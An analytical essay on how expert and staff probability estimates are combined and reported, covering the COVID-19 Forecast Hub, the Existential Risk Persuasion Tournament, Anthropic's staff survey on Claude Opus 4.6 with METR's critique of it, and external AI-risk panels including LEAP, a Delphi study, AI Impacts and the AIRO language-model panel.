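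The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had no past seasons to learn from. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups and combined them with equal weights. Each group gave quantiles for the number of deaths, and at first the Hub took the mean of the groups' answers at each quantile. In late July 2020 it switched to the median because occasional forecasts badly out of line with the reported data had distorted the mean.

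In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble with 27 individual models. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, while the individual models' performance varied greatly over time and between places. Only about two-thirds of them beat a naive baseline. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) tested alternatives to the Hub's method. They concluded that the equal-weight median is a good choice when forecasters' relative performance is unstable, and that weights based on past accuracy can help when some forecasters have consistently performed well.

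The Hub's switch shows that a fixed rule can change without becoming discretionary, as long as the new formula applies only to forecasts that the organisers have not yet seen.

The reason for preferring the median in epidemic forecasting, that it limits the effect of outliers, is harder to apply to AI risk. When one epidemic model predicts ten times as many deaths as the others, its forecast often rests on a misreading of the data, and the death counts over the following weeks will show the error. An expert who gives a much higher probability of a rare catastrophe than the others may be the only one to have seen the danger, and a year without a catastrophe would be little evidence against their estimate.

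Both projects show that a rule chosen beforehand can forecast well on data that nobody had yet seen. This matters because it is easy to find a formula that would have worked in the past. But neither project compared committing to a rule early with committing late. The influenza result compares one fixed rule with another, and the COVID-19 results compare combinations with individual models. A direct test on AI risk would give two groups of analysts the same expert answers. One group would have to name its formula before reading them, the other would choose afterward, and both would be scored on questions that later resolve. The analysts would also need a reason to want a particular result, because otherwise they would have little temptation to choose selectively.

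An invented example shows what such a test might find. Suppose the true risk is always 4%, and a company has two formulas, each of which gives 2% half the time and 6% the other half. To make the effect as clear as possible, let the two formulas vary independently of each other. A company that always uses the same formula and one that always reports the lower result would compare as follows:

| | Same formula every time | Lower of the two results |
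|---|---|---|
| Average reported risk | 4% | 3% |
| How often the report is 5% or more | 50% | 25% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0388 |

The selective company understates the risk by a quarter and holds back half as many systems, yet its Brier score is no worse, because every report is still two percentage points from the true risk and the score does not depend on the direction of the error. If the company could choose among four such formulas, its average report would fall to 2.25%. Real formulas applied to the same answers tend to rise and fall together, so choosing among them would usually lower the average by less.

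The bias would eventually show up in the outcomes, because 4% of the harms would happen while the company reported an average of 3%. But that gap would reach two standard errors only after roughly 1,500 resolved questions, and no company will ever have that many about severe harms. A reader can therefore rule out selective reporting only by seeing the rule beforehand.

Fixing the averaging rule in advance mainly prevents the analyst from choosing a number because it is convenient. This improves calibration if the analyst would otherwise have biased the result in one direction, but not if the analyst would have chosen honestly. It can even make a forecast worse, because an honest analyst can no longer correct for something nobody foresaw when the rule was set.

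### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested averages on questions that included some about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity. They made forecasts on 172 questions in all, explained their reasoning, and tried to change one another's minds. They could win money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

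Experts and superforecasters were far apart on the long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% and the median superforecaster's as 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not bring the two groups materially closer. Organisers of a risk panel therefore can't assume that discussion will narrow disagreement enough to make the choice of formula unimportant.

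By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast would have been more accurate than about 84% of participants.

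Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group medians did slightly better than the no-change method, though the evidence for that is weak, and they did not beat the trend method. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned either quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A method that always predicts no change will do well on such questions until something changes, but a panel on catastrophic risk is meant to warn of such changes.

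AI progress was where things changed. Participants had given probabilities for how well AI systems would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They had also forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually occurred:

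| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, and averaging their answers could not have prevented this because any average of 2.3% and 8.6% lies between the two. Extremising would have increased the error, since squaring the odds turns the experts' 8.6% into 0.9%. Averaging could not have corrected the forecasts for climate technology either, where both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

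The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, but no better across all the questions. This is only modest evidence for including AI specialists on a panel, because the same rapid improvement in AI systems lay behind all four outcomes, which makes them closer to one surprise than to four.

The form of a question may also bias all participants in the same way. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who estimated extinction risk as odds gave figures about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less. Even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the difference between the mean and the median.

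The institute also found that forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters give similar estimates of catastrophe on average, a panel that weights them by their short-run scores will get roughly the same mean as one that weights them equally.

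Skilled forecasters disagree about long-run risks much as other forecasters do, and nobody can yet score them on those risks. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for judging catastrophes. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether artificial general intelligence will exist by then, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Those answers will cover about eight years, which is much closer to the horizon on which the two groups disagree than the period covered by the present results.

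## Staff estimates inside an AI company

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could win money for accuracy, and no product launch depended on their answers. When an AI company surveys its own staff about what a model can do, the respondents work for the company that wants to release it. Anthropic's surveys show what can happen to such answers before the company publishes them.

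### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules that call for extra precautions once a model becomes capable enough. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of the policy's thresholds was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Automated tests had helped show that earlier models fell short of this threshold, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to rule out that it had reached it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff.

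Anthropic asked staff members whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes and run other programs). Eleven said this was unlikely, which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

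Anthropic then contacted those last five people. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic writes that all five either had been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its summary of the survey reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement.

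METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question in a way that put the model below the threshold. Anthropic's explanation was that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it makes the answer missing, and Anthropic had counted it as a no. The same 16 people's answers could have produced any of these reports:

| Way of reporting | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely or already possible | No direct answer | Where the mean probability could lie |
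|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 | 16% to 66% |
| As published after follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 50% |
| After follow-up, missing answer shown | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0% to 50%, for 15 people |
| After follow-up, keeping the first answer if there was no new one | 15 | 1 | 0 | 3% to 53% |

The system card gives the first-round counts in its detailed section on the survey, but the conclusions near the front give only the zero.

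Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yeses would matter, but it broadly expected a model that had crossed the threshold to get many of them, across most or all of the company's fields of work. Five out of 16 is arguably not "many". If Anthropic had written down beforehand that it would treat the threshold as crossed only if at least half of the respondents said yes, the five yeses would have fallen short, and it could have published the first answers without contacting anyone. The blogger thezvi asked in *Claude Opus 4.6* how many yeses would have forced the company to act, and whether it was more than one.

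There is an example in the same system card of how publishing a numerical threshold helps readers. In a trial of whether the model could help experts plan the construction of a virus, an earlier threshold counted a model as dangerous if the group using it averaged fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes out of 18. Anthropic lowered this to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to count as dangerous. Because Anthropic published both figures, readers can check that the change made no difference for Opus 4.6, since the group using it averaged 6.6 mistakes, which is above both thresholds.

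### Why nobody can calculate the average probability

The five experts on the System X panel would all have ticked "unlikely" on Anthropic's form, since the highest answer was 40%. The organisers would have reported "0 of 5", although the panel's mean was 10.5%. They would have reported the same result if all five had answered 49% or all five had answered zero.

The ranges in the table come from placing every answer at the bottom of its category and then at the top. For the first answers, the lowest possible mean is (11 × 0% + 5 × 50%)/16, or about 16%, and the highest is (11 × 50% + 5 × 100%)/16, or about 66%. This assumes that someone who called the model ready already would have put the chance at 50% or more. Using the middle of each category would give a single figure, but the answers don't support it, because nothing on the form shows whether "unlikely" meant 2% or 45%.

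The range is still narrow enough to show how much the follow-up mattered. Suppose Anthropic had promised to take precautions if the mean reached 10%. The first answers would have triggered that rule even if all eleven people who said "unlikely" had meant zero. After the follow-up, the mean could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%, so nobody could have said whether the rule applied. The follow-up would have changed the median much less, because the middle answers were in the lowest category both times.

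Thezvi argues that 50% is the wrong dividing line. To rule out a dangerous capability, a company has to show that the model is very unlikely to have it, so if staff put the chance at 10%, the company should act as if the model has crossed the threshold. I find this persuasive, because sixteen people can each consider something less likely than not without having ruled it out. The form could support such a decision only if its categories divided at the probability that would change what the company did.

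Even exact percentages would have been awkward to average, because staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their own domain. Someone who maintains training infrastructure could answer 60% and someone who designs experiments could answer 5%, and both could be right about their own field, but the mean would not be accurate for either. The published counts do not show which fields the five yeses came from, although Anthropic's test was whether yeses came from most or all fields.

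### What a follow-up can correct

Survey organizers have good reason to contact people whose answers look wrong, like the participant in the reef study who wrote 60 instead of 0.6. A respondent who says that the model can replace a researcher but can't manage a week's work has probably misread one of the questions. The threshold Anthropic asked about was also unfamiliar, and people could easily confuse it with the much lower one of doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks.

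People can misread a yes-or-no question in either direction, so checking only the yes answers can produce an undercount. Suppose 20 employees answer such a question, and five of them believe that the model could do the job. If one-fifth of each group ticks the wrong box, four of the five believers and three of the 15 doubters say yes. If the organisers speak only to those seven, they will report four, even if everyone is honest and every mistake is corrected, because they miss the believer who ticked no. If they speak to all 20 and correct every mistake, they will report the true figure of five.

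Organisers can avoid this by contacting everyone whose own answers contradict each other, whichever way they answered. In the same survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The organisers had equally good reason to contact anyone who reported a gain near the top of that range but thought the model unlikely to replace a junior colleague.

METR also pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. Thezvi wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to answer yes. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure. It knew more than thezvi but saw only summaries of the conversations.

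### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in its broader *Risk Report* (2026), which rates the risk from automated research as "very low". Anthropic infers from the survey that the model can't easily replace its entry-level researchers, so the model can't automate AI research, and so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR reviewed that argument and graded each of its objections. A "significant" objection creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a "minor" one is very unlikely to change the conclusion. METR did not use its third grade, "critical".

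| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest option covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
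| The title and wording leaned towards ruling the capability out | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The form said "modest" scaffolding improvements, but the Risk Report left out "modest" | Minor |

The objection about staff judgement comes from METR. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it sceptical that people can gauge such effects on their own work. It was especially doubtful that staff could judge how much a model they had barely used might improve with better tools. Anthropic had some evidence that the improvement could be quite large. On one programming test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Thezvi hoped that everyone who gave an opinion knew about the experimental version.

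Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was the safety level at issue, and Anthropic told staff at the top of the form that their answers were a main input to ruling it in or out. METR did not think it inappropriate to state the purpose, but thought this might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. The heading above the crucial question was a clearer fault, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see what answer the organisers expected.

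A larger survey would reduce sampling error. If the 16 had been a random sample of a large workforce and all had said "unlikely", as many as 17% of the workforce could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic can survey more people than that. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a separate study of how staff use Claude, and the same calculation for 132 people gives about 2%. But these percentages measure how many employees hold an opinion, not whether it is correct. Colleagues who have the same employer, see the same test results and fill in the same badly worded form will also make many of the same errors, so METR was probably right to treat the sample size as a smaller problem than the answer options. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or a form that accepts any percentage.

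METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the survey. It had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. It was also unsure whether showing that a model can't fully automate research is enough to call the risk low. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction.

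Staff had judged what the model could become within three months if someone improved its tools. Those three months were over by May, but the question remained unsettled. Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February, so few of them probably had much reason to spend the spring finding out how capable they could make the older one.

### Access and the right to veto

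Much of what METR criticised was not public. METR could comment on the form's title and headings because Anthropic gave it the list of questions, and it learned of the missing answer through correspondence with the company. It also received an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. A reader with only the published documents could have objected to the 50% line and the selective follow-up, but not to the wording of the form.

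In return, METR agreed that Anthropic could veto the review and could redact sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement, although METR would have been free to indicate where redactions were made. METR wants future agreements to let the company make redactions but not veto the review.

The veto was less powerful than it sounds because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, at any point, that it was reviewing the report. If the company had blocked publication, outsiders could have learned that a review existed and asked why they couldn't read it. But they still wouldn't have known what was in it, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a draft even if no one invokes a veto.

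The review also came too late to affect the release, since METR officially began it on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released the model. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered two versions of the review on 27 April. One assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected, including acknowledging the missing answer. METR published both and recommended the original to readers.

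### From a survey to one officer's judgement

Anthropic lists an internal staff survey among the tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6. Its earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but for Opus 4.6 it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know the model well enough to judge it. Both points are fair, but changing who answers makes the surveys hard to compare. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than the heavy users had, presumably in part because the respondents were different.

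In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a survey of 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the last time, but that it had not held one this time.

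This is more informative than reporting "0 of 16", because it gives both the answers and the company's reason for doubting them. That reason is weak, though, because the numbers fell last time after Anthropic had questioned only the people who said yes.

If the one respondent and the four respondents are different people, 5 of 18 (28%) gave a high answer for Mythos Preview, compared with 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap in capability. With groups this small, chance alone could produce a difference of about 30 percentage points, so the surveys can't show whether opinion changed.

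By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Under the new version of its policy, the threshold is met if a model could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey still asked about an entry-level job. Anthropic called the results consistent with the model falling short of the new threshold, but relied on them much less than before. Its main reason for concluding that the model fell short was that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, made this qualitative judgement based on conversations with employees and observation of their work.

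This is an entirely discretionary way of combining opinions. The officer may have listened carefully to far more than 18 people, but outsiders can't tell how many there were, what they said or how the officer weighed their views. Anthropic concedes that the basis for the judgement is hard to make legible. The survey had faults, but it produced counts that METR and others could criticise.

Anthropic also relied on employees' accounts to judge whether AI had accelerated the improvement of its models. It compared the recent pace of improvement with the earlier pace, using three possible dividing points between the two periods. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so some implied more than a doubling, and Anthropic published the whole range. It concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, partly because the people behind the advances told interviewers that they had made them without significant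 help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, since the details are confidential.

Anthropic also changed how it summarised staff estimates. For Opus 4.6, it reported a mean productivity increase of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 people answered and only one said 700%, that answer raised the mean from about 115% to 152%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of roughly four times normal productivity, and a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers. The switch probably didn't affect the conclusion, because Anthropic estimates that productivity would have to rise about ten times further before overall progress doubled. But readers can't use the two figures to measure how much more useful the newer model was.

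Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Pressures on employees who estimate

Employees may bias their answers without anyone asking them to, most obviously for money. Those who hold shares in their company lose if a delayed release lowers its value. The effect on any one answer should be small when the answers are averaged, since one person in 16 can barely move an average. The incentive is stronger when the headline result is a count such as "0 of 16", because every respondent knows that a single yes would change "none" to "some".

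Rank adds to the pressure. At Anthropic, the survey on Opus 4.6 informed the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether the model had crossed the threshold. Junior employees who ticked "already possible" would have been giving those two an inconvenient answer. The question was also uncomfortable because it asked staff whether software could do the job of an entry-level colleague. Some may have been reluctant to say so about people they work with or about their own work.

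The direct messages show that respondents were not anonymous to the organisers. That alone is normal, since the facilitator of an IDEA panel usually knows who gave which answer and needs to know to sort out misunderstandings. But that facilitator questions people at both ends of the range and should have no stake in the result. In a company survey, a colleague asks "did you really mean that?", and asks only the people who gave inconvenient answers. Those people also learn that ticking "unlikely" is the quickest way to finish the next survey.

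Launch dates make all of this worse. Anthropic acknowledges that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to help fix problems with its tests of that model, and warns that tight deadlines may lead teams to accept changes they don't fully understand. Answering yes days before a launch, unlike answering no, creates work for people who have no time to spare.

A finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have added little to Anthropic's obligations. The policy would have required the company to maintain security measures it already had in place and to explain how it was managing the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write that explanation for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". Lowering the stakes like this is a good way to protect the honesty of an estimate,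 but it only works if the respondents know about the promise.

Employees' estimates can also be too high. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. Enthusiasm for a new tool can evidently inflate an estimate, just as loyalty can lower one. Anthropic says it investigated only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had overlooked or underrated.

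## Estimates from external panels

Unlike a company's employees, most members of outside panels have no stake in whether it releases a model, so the company or a regulator may look to them for a more neutral estimate. By October 2026 there were four prominent panels.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to language models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to question 272 experts for MIT and the University of Queensland. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published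 its fourth survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised the results.

| | Who answered | When | Event | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Median | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| MIT and Queensland Delphi study | Specialists in AI risk | September–November 2025 | One category of AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Mean | 21.5% by late 2030 for the highest category |
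| AI Impacts survey | 1,580 authors of AI research | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Mean and median | Mean 18.3%, median 10% |
| AIRO | Four language models | 10 September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Unweighted median | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the rows describe three different events. Only LEAP and AIRO cover nearly the same event.

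### When the panels chose their formulas

AIRO comes closest to a fixed rule. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the formula and the method for choosing the models, and a computer applies both every week. Readers can't check whether the institute chose the median before it saw the first forecasts, because it announced the rule and those results together, but the rule was already public before each later week's results.

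LEAP reports medians, as the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did in 2022. A reader could have guessed that the ninth round would use the median, but the institute mentions no commitment to it in its account of that round. The habit still gives some protection against choosing a formula to suit the results, since a sudden switch to the mean would attract attention.

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and reported the means. In their methods section, they explain why they preferred averages to a test for consensus, but don't mention committing to the mean before the survey. They did define a catastrophe beforehand. After a pilot, they raised its financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

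AI Impacts published both the mean and the median of its survey responses, so anyone who quotes the survey can choose the more convenient figure.

### Why LEAP and the Delphi study are so far apart

The highest Delphi estimate, 21.5%, is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%, although both cover the period to 2030. The gap would be wider if both estimates covered the same risks, because the Delphi figure is for one of 24 categories of risk ("AI possessing dangerous capabilities"), while LEAP's is for AI as a whole.

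Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of the event. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people. The Delphi experts could count a million deaths as a catastrophe, or $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy. An expert could therefore give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Axios nevertheless reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) that the mass harm "could kill millions".

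LEAP shows how much the definition can affect the estimate. Its median expert gave a 2% chance by 2050 to the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 62% chance by the same date to a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both estimates come from the same panel and use the same formula.

For the near term, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which is much closer to the Delphi study's 21.5% than to 0.3%, although multiplying two medians gives only an approximate answer. The smaller disaster also differs from the Delphi event because it requires far fewer deaths but excludes intangible harms.

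The financial threshold of $100 billion also left room for interpretation. The Delphi experts judged harm over five years, and the scale did not specify that the losses had to come from a single event. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $170 billion. An expert who attributed most of it to AI could reach the threshold by adding up ordinary fraud. Another might have read the label on the same part of the scale, "economic collapse", and imagined something far worse than a $100 billion loss, which is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

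Several other differences push the Delphi figure up:

- **The scenario.** The experts assumed that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. When they assumed "pragmatic" measures instead, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. LEAP's figure of 0.3% assumes no particular policy, and some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.
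- **Recruitment.** Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves, and others were suggested by colleagues. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so only 120 of the 272 had the expertise to rate dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried. Nobody knows by how much this raised the estimates, but in the 2022 tournament the median expert's probability of extinction was six times the median superforecaster's.
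- **The answer form.** An expert who wanted to give catastrophe a 0.3% chance had to assign it less than a third of one point out of 100. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks received at least 5% for catastrophe, including toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups than for others. Some experts may have put a few points on every level regardless of the subject.
- **The formula.** If 95 of 100 experts answer 0.3% and five answer 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 0.79%. Reporting the mean could therefore raise the result severalfold, but a factor of 70 would take a much more lopsided set of answers.

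These effects overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. LEAP asked its experts later, when AI systems were more capable, and got the lower answer, so the difference in dates doesn't obviously explain the gap.

The Delphi figures can also be misused by combining them across risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but if they all described the same disaster, it could be as low as 21.5%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's press release, says the figures should not be combined because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

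The study also gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so it shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how far the experts might be from the truth. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

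### Mean and median within one survey

The AI Impacts survey avoids most of these complications because its mean (18.3%) and median (10%) come from the same people answering the same question. A government that had promised to act at 15% would have to act if it used the mean, but not if it used the median.

Portfolio also gives enough detail to show which respondents account for the difference. Across three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. If those below 10% averaged 3% and those between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% of respondents would have to average about 52%, and would contribute about three-quarters of the mean. Even if everyone else answered as high as their group allowed, that 26% would still contribute nearly two-fifths.

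The median has a different weakness here: because people like round numbers, a few changed answers can move it a long way. Only 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would probably have been 5%, as it was in the previous survey, in 2023. The apparent doubling of concern could therefore come from a fairly small number of changed answers. Publishing the share of respondents above several levels, as AI Impacts did, makes such a jump easier to interpret.

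Neither figure necessarily represents the whole field. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It excluded people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

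### How panels of language models work

AIRO selects its panel by formula too. It takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with only one model allowed from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads the sources it selects, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

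The four forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. If that median is the average of the middle two forecasts, as is standard for four numbers, those two add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. Unusually, the mean is lower than the median, because the outlier is the low forecast.

AIRO's headline figure can change for reasons unrelated to the risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported in October that the forecast for 2050 was below 5%, down from 6% at launch. The drop may have occurred because the models found reassuring news, because a newly released model replaced one of the original four, or because the same models answered slightly differently on another run. The institute publishes each model's forecast separately, which helps distinguish these explanations.

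In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) imitate a human panel more closely. They give one language model several personas, each with a different professional background, and ask each persona for an estimate and its reasons. Another model instance, acting as mediator, writes an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments, and the personas then answer again. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for most single values, the median for skewed quantities, and an equal-weight combination when the personas give percentiles.

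A test of the estimates' accuracy used three cybersecurity benchmarks on which other researchers had already measured the success rates of AI agents. Five personas predicted each result from the others, with only that result hidden. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

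The estimates also responded sensibly to the evidence. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, and on two benchmarks the correlation was negative. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. This suggests that the models used prior information about those agents, not only patterns in the numbers.

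These tests are encouraging for estimating how well AI systems perform at hacking, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophes. An error of five points is small for a success rate of 40%, but far larger than a risk of 0.3%. The benchmark tests also used a single round of estimates, so they didn't test whether the Delphi-style feedback helps. The personas' ranges were far too narrow on some benchmarks, containing the true value between 39% and 80% of the time.

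Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts, including some who had estimated the effect of AI on malware development in an earlier study by Murray and colleagues. The panels and the human experts agreed on most quantities and differed most where every panel was very uncertain, such as on open-ended counts. In a ransomware study, the researchers traced one systematic difference to an ambiguous question. After they clarified the question and ran the panel again, its estimates were consistent with the human ones.

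It is useful to be able to rerun a panel within hours, and the models' written reasons helped to locate the ambiguity. But quick reruns also create a new opportunity for selective reporting. A company that dislikes an answer can reword the question, change the personas or try again with almost no effort. A fixed rule for a panel of models therefore has to cover the prompt, the models and the number of runs as well as the formula.

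### The models' forecasting record

The main evidence for trusting AIRO comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Its questions come from both regularly updated data, such as share prices, and prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

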